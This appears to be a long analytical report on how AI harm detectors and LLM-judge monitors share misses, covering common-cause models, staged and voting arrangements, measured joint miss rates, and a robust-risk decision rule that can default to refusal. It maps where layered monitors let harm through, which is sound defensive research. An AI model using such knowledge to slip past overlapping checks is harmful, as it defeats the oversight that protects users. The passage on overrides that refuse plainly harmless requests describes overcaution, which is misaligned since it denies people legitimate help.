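Reliability engineers had a simpler way of allowing for shared failures in hardware. The beta factor, β, is the probability that, when one component fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. For two similar detectors with miss rate e, a simple version of the model divides the misses into a shared part, βe, and a separate part, (1 − β)e, and treats the separate parts as independent:

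joint miss rate ≈ βe + [(1 − β)e]²

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites sparse hardware data with beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4. If detectors behaved similarly, a miss rate of 5% would imply a shared part between 0.35% and 2% of harmful outputs. There is no particular reason to expect hardware figures to apply to detectors, but in this example the shared part is larger even at the lowest beta factor, since the separate part adds at most 0.22%.

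If every detector misses whenever the common cause is present, the shared part βe is the same quantity that γ limits. But γ is a share of all harmful outputs, while β is a share of one detector's misses, so a single γ corresponds to several values of β when the detectors have unequal miss rates. In the running case, a γ of 1% is 20% of A's misses, 12.5% of B's and 10% of C's.

The choice matters when a developer improves a detector. Suppose retraining cuts A's miss rate from 5% to 2.5%. If beta stays at 20%, the shared part falls from 1% to 0.5%. But retraining may fix only the misses specific to A. The shared part then stays at 1%, beta rises to 40%, and the joint miss rate barely changes. Littlewood raises this possibility for engineered systems and finds little hard evidence either way. Reusing an old beta for an improved detector is therefore risky, and keeping the old γ is the cautious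 choice.

The beta-factor and difficulty models also give different joint miss rates for larger sets of detectors. In the example with easy and hard outputs, a beta of about 0.4 reproduces the joint miss rate of 2.5% for two detectors. With a third detector, the beta-factor model still gives about 2.4%, because every detector misses the shared part. The difficulty model gives 1.25%, because the third detector may catch hard outputs that the first two missed. Littlewood describes a case with cooling pumps where both models would agree. If one environment in ten is so harsh that every pump of a given type fails, and no pump fails anywhere else, a second pump of that type is useless. Difficulty is then always 0 or 1, its variance is at its maximum, and the joint failure rate reaches the minimum bound.

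### When one flag is not enough

All of these bounds limit the harm that gets through only if one flag is enough to block an output. Other arrangements let harm through in other ways. Suppose that B examines only what A flags and makes the final decision, like the second tier of OpenAI's misuse monitor. The system then misses whatever *either* detector misses, so its miss rate is

e₁ + e₂ − joint miss rate

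If both A and B must flag an output to block it, their combined miss rate is at most 5% + 8% = 13%, compared with at most 5% if either flag is enough. Overlap between their misses lowers the rate when both flags are required, because an output that both detectors miss counts only once. The rate is 12.6% if the detectors are independent, 10.8% if their correlation is 0.3, and 8% if B misses everything that A misses. A cautious developer therefore assumes the least possible overlap when both flags are required and the greatest possible overlap when one is enough.

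A majority vote misses a harmful output when at least two of the three detectors miss it. In 100 harmful outputs, A, B and C make at most 23 misses in total, and each failure of the vote requires at least two of those misses. So if we assume nothing about how their misses overlap, the vote can miss up to 11.5% of harmful outputs, which is worse than C alone.

| Arrangement | Harm gets through if | Miss rate if independent | Upper bound with no assumption |
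|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag from A, B or C blocks | all three miss | 0.04% | 5% |
| A majority of A, B and C blocks | at least two miss | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| B checks only what A flags | A or B misses | 12.6% | 13% |

The reverse holds for false alarms. When any flag blocks an output, one detector's mistake is enough to block a harmless one, so the false alarm rates can add up. A harmless output is blocked less easily when both stages must agree, because both have to flag it wrongly.

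*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while the model writes. The probe uses almost no compute, so it checks every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Because the probe only refers exchanges and does not refuse them, the developers could set its threshold low and tolerate many false alarms.

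A harmful exchange that the probe scores below its threshold gets through, however easily the larger classifier would have caught it. The second stage is less simple, because the system does not rely on the larger classifier alone. It calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Positive scores point towards harm and negative scores away from it. If the cut-off for blocking were zero, a probe score of 3 would outweigh a classifier score of −3, and the system would block the exchange. With a probe score of 1, the same classifier score would let it through. The larger classifier's own miss rate is therefore the wrong number for the second stage. The developer needs the miss rate of the combined score, and the easiest way to get it is to test on harmful exchanges that the probe has referred. The miss rate of the whole system is then

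e(probe) + [1 − e(probe)] × (miss rate of the combined score on referred harm)

This formula is exact even if the two stages' errors are dependent, because the second rate already reflects any overlap. If the probe failed to refer 1% of harmful exchanges and the combined score missed 5% of the rest, the system would miss 5.95% overall. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a first stage that uses little compute can add few misses if its threshold is low enough.

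Some detection systems combine their detectors by a secret rule. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, grades chatbots by the share of their responses that violate its standard. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that several language models judge each response. Some are safety classifiers fine-tuned for the benchmark, and others are general models given written instructions. MLCommons keeps the models and the rule for combining their verdicts secret so that developers cannot use them to filter an unsafe chatbot's responses and earn a perfect score.

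Ghosh and colleagues say they chose the rule mainly to minimise violations labelled as safe and to give repeatable results, and that it wrongly labels many safe responses as violations. This would fit a rule under which one judge's vote is enough to label a response a violation, but a majority vote with low thresholds could produce the same pattern. An outsider who multiplied the judges' miss rates, or took the smallest, would be assuming a rule that MLCommons has not published. The fine-tuned judges also learned from a common set of human labels, so a harm that the annotators overlooked could cause them all to miss it. An outsider needs the whole jury's miss rate, measured against labels from people who did not supply its training data.

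## How far detector errors overlap in measured systems

The possible bounds on joint misses range from the product of the detectors' miss rates to the smallest of those rates, and only measurement can show where real detectors fall in that range. The classic measurement is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. There are few comparable measurements for AI harm detectors, and those are recent.

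### Rules and language-model judges on the same actions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. One bad action, such as deleting a live database, can do lasting damage, so developers often check each proposed action with fixed rules and then with an LLM judge. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often such detectors miss the same actions. Yang tested five detectors on 1,119 labelled actions from three collections, with 560 of the actions labelled "block". One detector was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

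Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both would miss about 6 of the same actions (1.1%), but they both missed 29 (5.2%). The rules missed 75 actions, but Opus and the rules both missed only 7 (1.3%), close to the 8 expected under independence.

| Pair | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 6.2 | 1.32 |
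| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 10.0 | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 10.0 | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 7.9 | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7.9 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 12.7 | 2.13 |

The last column is Yang's measure of what a set of detectors is worth. It gives the number of independent detectors that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each had the set's typical miss rate:

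effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Haiku and Opus together equal ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32 effective layers, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent one would. All four judges together equal 1.65 effective layers if only a "block" verdict counts as a catch.

Complete overlap gives a score of 1 only when the miss rates are equal. If one detector misses 1% of harmful outputs and another misses 20%, including everything the first misses, the second adds nothing, but the formula still gives 1.48. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score beside each result. This minimum is between 1.00 and 1.12 for the pairs in the table.

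The evidence that the rules are nearly independent of the judges is weaker than the evidence that the judges overlap with each other. With 7 joint misses in 560, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is about 2.3%, well above the 1.4% that independence predicts. None of the four rule-judge pairs passed the formal test Yang had planned for whether they were close enough to independent. So although Yang detected no dependence, the data do not rule it out.

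A detector's errors can be independent of another detector's and still be frequent. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of the collections, one of which their developers had used to tune them. In the third, which covered cloud systems that the rules were not written for, they missed 46 of 87. Even if its errors are independent, a detector with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other detector misses.

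Every detector missed most cases in another research team's collection of 558 risky command-line snippets. Yang rescaled the effective layers so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. On this collection, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another, but too much for their miss rates to be multiplied safely.

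Nobody adapted the actions in any of these tests to evade the detectors, so the measured miss rates do not bound the miss rates under an adversary.

### When "send to human review" counts as a catch

The detectors could also refer an action to a human reviewer, and the table counts every referral as a catch. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than the other detectors did. By the table's count it missed only 8, which made it by far the most accurate detector. Counting referrals as misses instead raises its total to 55, or 9.8%, which is no better than typical, and raises its joint misses with Haiku from 6 to 31.

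Changing whether referrals count as catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting them as catches favoured GPT-5.5 each time. Neither count is right for every system. Without a reviewer, a referral stops an action only if the software holds it by default. When there is a reviewer, the result depends on the reviewer's miss rate. If reviewers approved a fifth of the dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 referred to them, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be about 3.1%. A developer who publishes a joint miss rate therefore needs to state which verdicts count as catches.

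### What a new detector adds

Yang's data support choosing a second detector by how many of the first one's misses it catches. If referrals count as misses, any three judges that included GPT-5.5 missed between 19 and 25 of the 560 actions. The rules caught 17 to 22 of these, while the remaining judge caught at most 6.

A lower miss rate alone was a poor guide to whether a detector would catch what the judges missed. Adding a package of rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the added rules caught none of the dangerous actions that any set of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, yet for every set of three judges, it caught at least two that the set had missed.

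The miss rates of single judges were also unstable. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 when Yang repeated the test. In the first test, Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5, and usually only a log field showed the switch. The overlap between judges changed much less. With referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges amounted to 1.22 to 1.44 effective layers in the first test and 1.20 to 1.37 in the second.

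### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

To separate overlap caused by shared flaws from overlap caused by hard-to-detect actions, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many *other* detectors missed it, then checked how much of the excess overlap remained among actions of similar difficulty.

When the other two judges set the difficulty score, difficulty accounted for 54% of the excess joint misses, or 62% with referrals counted as misses. When the rules also contributed to the score, the shares fell to 32% and 48%. The rules' misses carry little information about which actions judges find hard, so including them makes the score a less precise measure of that difficulty.

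The remaining overlap is not evidence that the judges share a flaw, because a score based on two other judges can take only three values, and actions with the same score still vary in difficulty. Yang also tested for a specific shared weakness for encoded or disguised commands. Judges missed these together less often than other actions of similar difficulty, though the comparison included very few joint misses.

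### An estimate of gamma

Yang does not estimate the common-cause mass, γ, but the counts for Haiku and Opus allow a rough estimate. Suppose that both judges miss everything when the common cause is present, and that otherwise each misses a share e₀ independently. Then

γ + (1 − γ) · e₀ = 59/560

γ + (1 − γ) · e₀² = 29/560

The solution is e₀ ≈ 6.0% and γ ≈ 4.8%. On this reading, about 27 of the 29 joint misses come from the common cause and about 2 are coincidental.

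A third judge of the same kind would then catch very little of what the first two miss. The joint miss rate would fall only from 5.2% to about 4.9% (4.8% + 95.2% × (6.0%)³), whereas multiplying three miss rates of 10.5% would give 0.12%. The result for the actual third Anthropic judge, Sonnet, fits this prediction. All three judges missed the same 26 actions, or 4.6%.

That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the counts for Haiku and Opus are equally consistent with some actions being harder to judge than others. For example, each judge might miss 53% of the hardest 18% of actions and 1% of the rest. In that case, a third judge of equal quality would lower the joint miss rate to about 2.8%. Sonnet's results can't show which account is right, because it missed many more actions than the other two, and a weaker judge could leave about 26 joint misses under either account.

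The estimate is also imprecise. Sampling error alone gives γ an approximate 95% interval from 3.0% to 6.7%. Wrong labels can also inflate γ, because a harmless action labelled "block" counts as a joint miss when both judges correctly allow it. If 10 of the 29 joint misses were mislabelled in this way, γ would be 3.1%. Counting joint misses directly avoids the need for γ. All three Anthropic judges missed 26 actions, which gives an upper limit of 6.4% on their joint miss rate with 95% confidence.

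An estimate of γ also applies only to the set of detectors it was measured on, because a common cause of misses in some detectors may not affect others. With referrals counted as misses, the three Anthropic judges all missed the same 32 of the 560 actions. GPT-5.5 blocked 13 of these, and the rules caught 17 of the other 19. Only 2 actions got past all five detectors, which puts the upper limit on their joint miss rate at 1.1%.

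The estimated common cause accounts for 46% of Haiku's and Opus's misses. That is higher than any beta factor in Littlewood's hardware data and more than twice the 20% assumed for detector A. If A, B and C were language models as similar to one another as Haiku and Opus, γ would be about 2.3%, which is 46% of A's 5%.

### Panels of judges on other tasks

Larger studies have measured shared errors among language models, but mostly on tasks other than harm detection. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority label of 100 people. Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

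effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula divides k by the same design effect that applies to repeated outputs from one prompt. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time. The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as its best member on this dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on two others. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree.

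In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges gave only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on tasks of this kind. They also tested a different panel on 1,000 online comments with human toxicity labels, which is closer to harm detection. By a related measure, that panel's errors were about as varied as those of 2.8 independent human annotators. However, people, not AI, wrote the comments, and the measure does not separate misses from false alarms.

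Effective votes describe how far averaging the judges reduces random error, while effective layers describe how often all of them fail together. Kohli's nine judges are worth 2.2 effective votes, but their 51 joint errors correspond to about 2.6 effective layers. Yang's Haiku and Opus are worth more effective votes (1.40) than effective layers (1.32). A joint miss rate calculated from effective votes can therefore be too high or too low.

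In Kohli's results, differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of independent judges. When Kohli grouped items more finely, this share rose to between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, whereas Yang used the errors of other detectors. The same items may be hard for different language models but easy for people, and human disagreement would not reveal this.

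### Whether different vendors help

Using judges from several companies is the most obvious way to diversify. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this on RewardBench, which covers general quality, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety. In both datasets, a judge picks the better of two responses.

| Judges | Error correlation, RewardBench | Effective votes | Error correlation, PKU-SafeRLHF | Effective votes |
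|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| All six of these frontier models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| All eleven models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.25 | 3.1 |

The three leading models from different companies shared more errors than the three Google models. On RewardBench, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adjusting for which items were hard for the small models left the correlation between frontier models' errors almost unchanged on RewardBench and lowered it only slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF.

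Mixing strong and weak models reduced error correlation more than mixing models from different companies. On RewardBench, the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had an average correlation of 0.07. But a majority vote of the three leading models was slightly more accurate than a vote of all eleven (93.3% against 91.5%), because weak judges can outvote strong ones. This problem doesn't arise when one flag is enough to block an output, because the other detectors can't overrule that flag.

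Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they searched for better panels of five or seven judges. They replaced at most two judges from the top six for accuracy with judges ranked 15th or lower. This raised their measure of variety by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers far more models, with 349 on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the first set and 2.2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not joint miss rates. Two detectors that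 can only label an output "harmful" or "harmless" always agree when both are wrong.

Yang's data on dangerous actions show a similar pattern. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on 431 of the 560 actions to test another company's model. Pairing it with GPT-5.5 gave only 1.26 effective layers when referrals counted as misses, which is within the range for pairs of Anthropic judges. Pairing it with the rules gave 1.83.

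### Whether a different method helps

The rules in Yang's study are fundamentally different from the judges because they match text and use no language model. Other detectors may only look different. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no explanation. The tasks included grading essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

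The decision models and the LLM judges made largely the same mistakes. When the decision model Jev was wrong and most confident, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. The Decider is itself a fine-tuned language model, so it differs from an LLM judge much more in its output format than in how it works internally.

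Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a staged system in which the decision model passes the cases it is unsure of to a second stage. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and it mainly saved money. A second stage improves accuracy only where it is right and the first is wrong, and such cases were rare.

The evidence favours using a different method over using a different vendor, but most of the support for a different method comes from one set of pattern-matching rules. Yang did not test other fixed methods, such as limits on which tools an agent may use.

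### Guard models on harmful responses

Guard models, such as Llama Guard, are language models trained specifically to detect harm. Few, if any, published studies count the harmful AI responses that several guard models all miss. Most tests score each model separately, and some measure only agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds frequent disagreement between judges, but it uses no reference labels, so it cannot show which harmful responses the judges all missed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.60 between the guard models MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and lower agreement with Llama Guard. The kappa was measured on text collected for training models, and it includes agreement on harmless text.

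Two detectors' separate scores only loosely constrain their joint miss rate, the share of harmful examples that both miss. *BELLS-O* (2026) gives detection rates for several guard models on 100 harmful examples in each of 11 categories. Across all categories, OpenAI's moderation model missed 26% and Llama Guard 4 missed 30%. Given their category scores, their joint miss rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.7%.

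The catch rates by category suggest that the detectors' weaknesses overlap. The category in which Llama Guard 4 caught the least, 42%, was also the worst for Qwen3Guard and the second worst for WildGuard, although those two still caught 85% and 83%. For OpenAI's model and Llama Guard 4, multiplying the overall miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 7.7%. Multiplying them within each category and averaging the results gives 9.9%. The true rate is probably higher, because difficulty also varies within categories. Counting the joint misses directly would require each model's verdicts on individual items.

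Language is another likely common cause of detector errors. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested 20 safeguards on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. People had checked the translations, so the same content could be compared across languages. Performance in classifying responses fell by an average of 5.7 points on a 100-point scale from English to the Southeast Asian languages, with the lowest scores in Tamil and Burmese. On general safety topics, Llama Guard 4 lost 10.9 points, Qwen3Guard lost 1.5, and the general-purpose model Gemma 3 27B lost none. Average scores can't show whether the guards missed the same Tamil or Burmese responses, but they suggest that an unfamiliar language affects some guards far more than others.

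*HaloGuard 2.0* compiles scores for many guards in English and across 17 languages. For classifying responses, WildGuard scored 81 in English and 64 across the 17 languages, while Qwen3Guard's largest model scored 84 and 78. The English and multilingual scores come from different benchmarks, so part of each gap may be due to content rather than language.

A shared gap in training data could have the same effect. The first version of HaloGuard judged the user's prompt and largely ignored the response. Given a safe and a harmful response to the same prompt, it labelled both correctly only 13.9% of the time. In its training data, 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first word, so the prompt alone was usually enough to guess the label. HaloGuard's developers consider this typical of such data. If so, training would push other guards to rely on the prompt too.

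Tasawong and colleagues found a similar weakness in Llama Guard 3. When a harmful response followed a safe prompt, the model misclassified the pair more than 99% of the time, often treating both parts as safe. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, tended to flag too much. It might therefore complement Llama Guard 3 better than another guard trained on similar data would. Running both models on harmful responses to innocent-looking prompts would show how many both miss.

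## Worst-case risk over a set of plausible probabilities

A joint miss rate describes harmful outputs as a group, but a running system has to decide about one request at a time. Detectors can estimate how likely a request is to lead to harm, but the estimates come from calibration data, so they may be wrong for that request. Eslamimehr's SAGE architecture therefore evaluates each possible action by its robust risk.

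To calculate an action's robust risk, the developer lists the states a case might be in, estimates the probability of each, and assigns the action a loss between 0 and 1 in every state. The developer then chooses a set of plausible probability distributions over the states, called the ambiguity set. The robust risk is the action's largest expected loss over that set.

SAGE has five states, from benign to corroborated, imminent severe harm. The table gives invented figures for two possible responses to one request, a full answer and a limited one that leaves out practical detail.

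| State | Estimated probability | Loss from a full answer | Loss from a limited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (benign) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 (imminent severe harm) | 0.001 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the estimates are exactly right, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.015 × 0.3 + 0.004 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0102 for the full answer and 0.0009 for the limited answer.

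### The contamination set

SAGE's default ambiguity set lets a share ε of the probability go anywhere:

π = (1 − ε) · π̂ + ε · ν

Here π̂ is the estimated distribution and ν is any distribution over the five states. Statisticians call this a contamination model. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Peter Huber's work in the 1960s on estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. In SAGE, the contamination instead represents danger that the estimate may have left out.

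The expected loss splits into the same two parts. The first, (1 − ε) times the estimated loss, is fixed. The second is ε times an average of the losses under ν, and that average is highest when ν puts all its weight on the worst state. Therefore

robust risk = (1 − ε) · (estimated loss) + ε · (worst loss)

With ε = 0.02, the full answer's robust risk is 0.98 × 0.0102 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.030. If the developer has set a ceiling of 0.02, the full answer meets it at ε = 0 but exceeds it at ε = 0.02. The limited answer's robust risk at ε = 0.02 is 0.98 × 0.0009 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.005, which is well under the ceiling.

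Setting the formula equal to the ceiling gives the value of ε at which an action stops being acceptable:

(ceiling − estimated loss) / (worst loss − estimated loss)

The tolerable error in the probabilities is 0.0099 for the full answer and 0.096 for the limited one. The limited answer's tolerance is nearly ten times that of the full answer, mainly because its worst loss is a fifth as large.

### Three meanings of "envelope"

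SAGE's detector envelope is the highest score that any detector gives a case in one area of risk, such as cyberattacks. Its robust risk envelope is the robust risk defined above, which is a number. In the theory of coherent risk measures, which comes from finance, a risk envelope is instead a set of reweightings of the estimated probabilities.

The detector envelope is cautious in that one high score is enough to trigger the stricter treatment, but it is not an upper bound on the probability of harm. If every detector misses a harmful case, the highest score is still low. The highest score can also be too low when detectors agree. Suppose 0.1% of cases are harmful, and two detectors with independent errors each put the probability of harm at 40%. Each detector's evidence raises the odds of harm several hundredfold, so together they imply a probability above 99%, but the highest score is still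 40%.

A coherent risk measure turns an uncertain loss into a single number and satisfies certain axioms. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) requires, among other things, that the risk of a loss known in advance equals that loss, that an action has no higher risk than another if its loss is no higher in any state, and that doubling every loss doubles the risk. The risk of two combined losses must also be no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

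These axioms rule out some familiar safety margins, such as the average loss plus one standard deviation. An action that always causes a loss of 0.1 scores 0.1. An action that causes the same loss 99% of the time and none otherwise is never worse, but it scores 0.109 because its losses vary. Percentiles fail the axiom on combining losses, and they don't reflect how bad the rare outcomes are. For example, the full answer's loss is zero in 95% of cases, so its 95th percentile is zero.

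Rockafellar's central theorem is that every coherent risk measure of this kind is the largest expected loss over some risk envelope, and every risk envelope gives such a measure. Each member of the envelope multiplies the estimated probabilities by a set of factors that average 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2011), in *The Fundamental Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization and Statistical Estimation*, list the envelopes of common measures. Every factor is 1 for the plain average, while the worst case allows any non-negative factors that average 1. The contamination formula mixes these two measures, so it allows any factors that average 1 and are at least 1 − ε. At ε = 0.02, no state can lose more than 2% of its estimated probability.

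The match is exact only if every state has a positive estimated probability. Rockafellar's worst case multiplies each estimated probability by a factor, so a state estimated at zero stays at zero, whereas in SAGE ν can put weight on it.

Other coherent measures can give very different numbers. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in a chosen worst share of outcomes. For the full answer, the worst 2% of outcomes are states 3, 4 and 5, and their average loss is 0.0087 / 0.02 = 0.435. The contamination risk at ε = 0.02 is 0.030. Both calculations use 2%, but conditional value-at-risk measures how bad the rare outcomes are, while contamination risk measures how high the expected loss could be if the probabilities are slightly wrong. A ceiling chosen for one measure therefore can't be used for the other.

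### The Kullback-Leibler alternative

Instead of letting a fixed share of probability go anywhere, a developer can limit how far the whole distribution moves from the estimate. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance:

KL(π ‖ π̂) = Σ π_z · ln(π_z / π̂_z)

It is zero when the two distributions match. The ambiguity set contains every distribution whose divergence from the estimate is at most a chosen radius, η. The robust risk then comes from a search over one positive number, λ:

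robust risk = minimum over λ of [ λη + λ · ln( Σ π̂_z · e^(C_z / λ) ) ]

C_z is the action's loss in state z. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) derives this formula by treating λ as a penalty per unit of divergence. For a given λ, the worst distribution multiplies each estimated probability by e^(C_z / λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives more weight to states with high losses, but the penalty grows as the distribution moves further from the estimate. The term λη accounts for the divergence that the radius allows.

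With η = 0.023, the full answer's robust risk is about 0.030, the same as under contamination with ε = 0.02, but the two worst cases look quite different.

| State | Estimate | Worst case, contamination | Worst case, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Contamination makes the worst state 21 times as likely and slightly lowers the probabilities of the other states. The KL set spreads the increase over all the states with losses, which reasonably models an estimate that is somewhat too optimistic throughout.

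The KL set cannot add any weight to a state to which the estimate gives zero probability. If π̂_z is zero and π_z is not, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the divergence. Suppose the detectors assign a disguised harmful request probability 1 of being benign. The KL set then contains only that estimate, and the full answer's robust risk is zero however large the radius. Under contamination with ε = 0.02, the robust risk is 0.02. This is a serious weakness of the KL set, because the aim is to bound harm that detectors miss. Giving every state a small minimum probability would avoid it, but the developer would then have to justify that minimum, much as they must justify ε.

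Eslamimehr prefers contamination because an auditor can check its formula directly. The KL version isn't much harder to check, because any positive λ gives a valid upper limit and the developer can publish the λ it used. At λ = 0.5, the limit in the example is 0.5 × 0.023 + 0.5 × ln(1.0377), which is again 0.030.

### From robust risk to a decision

SAGE compares five actions: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that redirects the user, an internal review, and an incident process. It excludes the incident process unless someone outside the detection system has authorised it. The rule for choosing among the rest has a strict order:

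1. Calculate each action's robust risk and keep the actions at or below the ceiling.
2. Among these, choose the action with the lowest secondary loss, which covers refusals of harmless requests, intrusions on privacy, the burden of review, and delay.
3. If no action meets the ceiling, choose the one with the lowest robust risk.

Suppose that the secondary loss is 0 for the full answer, 0.3 for the limited answer and 1 for a refusal, and that a refusal carries no catastrophic risk. This example omits the internal review. With a ceiling of 0.02 and ε = 0, all three responses qualify and the system gives the full answer. At ε = 0.02, the full answer no longer qualifies, so the system gives the limited answer. If the ceiling were 0.004, the limited answer would not qualify either, and the system would refuse.

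The ceiling applies no matter how useful an action is. With a ceiling of 0.02, for example, an action with a robust risk of 0.021 is rejected in favor of a far less useful one at 0.019. Eslamimehr intends this, arguing that aggregate convenience cannot justify a rare response that helps someone cause a catastrophe. The rule suits harms of that kind better than ordinary ones. Withholding urgent medical information can also do great damage, but the rule treats an unnecessary refusal only as a secondary loss.

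SAGE overrides this choice if its measure of its own uncertainty is too high, or if the two lowest robust risks are too close together. It then sends the case to internal review, or refuses if nobody has authorised a review. The second condition is meant to catch close calls, but taken literally it can also catch plainly harmless requests. Refusal and internal review may both carry almost no catastrophic risk for such a request, so their risks are nearly equal and the override applies. A developer who adopts the rule would need to limit the comparison to actions whose ranking matters.

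### The floor set by ε

When an action's worst loss is 1, its robust risk is at least ε. Even if the estimate puts all the probability on the benign state, the formula gives (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε. With ε = 0.02, no improvement in the detectors could bring the full answer's robust risk below a ceiling of 0.01. The common-cause mass, γ, sets a similar lower limit on the joint miss rate.

The floor is ε times the worst loss, so a developer can lower it by finding evidence for a smaller ε or by reducing the damage the action could do in the worst state. The limited answer reduces the damage, and its floor is 0.004. Removing an agent's access to a live database might have the same effect. For catastrophic harms, lowering the worst loss is often more practical. If an action has a worst loss of 1, meeting a ceiling of one in a million would need an ε below one in a million, which nobody could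 establish from a sample of realistic size.

### Where ε can come from

Eslamimehr calls ε a "shift tolerance", which the developer declares in a signed release document before the system goes live. The formula takes that number as given. In Berger and Berliner's *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (1986), ε is the amount of error the analyst considers possible in probabilities elicited from a person. That is also a judgement, but the analyst can at least ask that person about it.

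Sampling can give part of the answer. If reviewers look at 149 random recent cases and find none of a kind missing from the calibration data, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the share of such cases is 2%. This depends on reviewers recognising unfamiliar cases, the same difficulty as with γ. The 2% is also an average over all traffic. If all the unfamiliar cases were in languages that make up 5% of traffic, 40% of the cases in those languages could be unfamiliar, and an ε of 0.02 would be far too small for them.

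Past errors can show that a proposed ε is too small. The contamination set contains a distribution only if that distribution gives every state at least 1 − ε times its estimated probability. If the system estimated that 95% of a group of cases were benign, but only 90% were later labeled benign, ε would have to be at least 1 − 90/95, or 5.3%, for the set to include the observed distribution.

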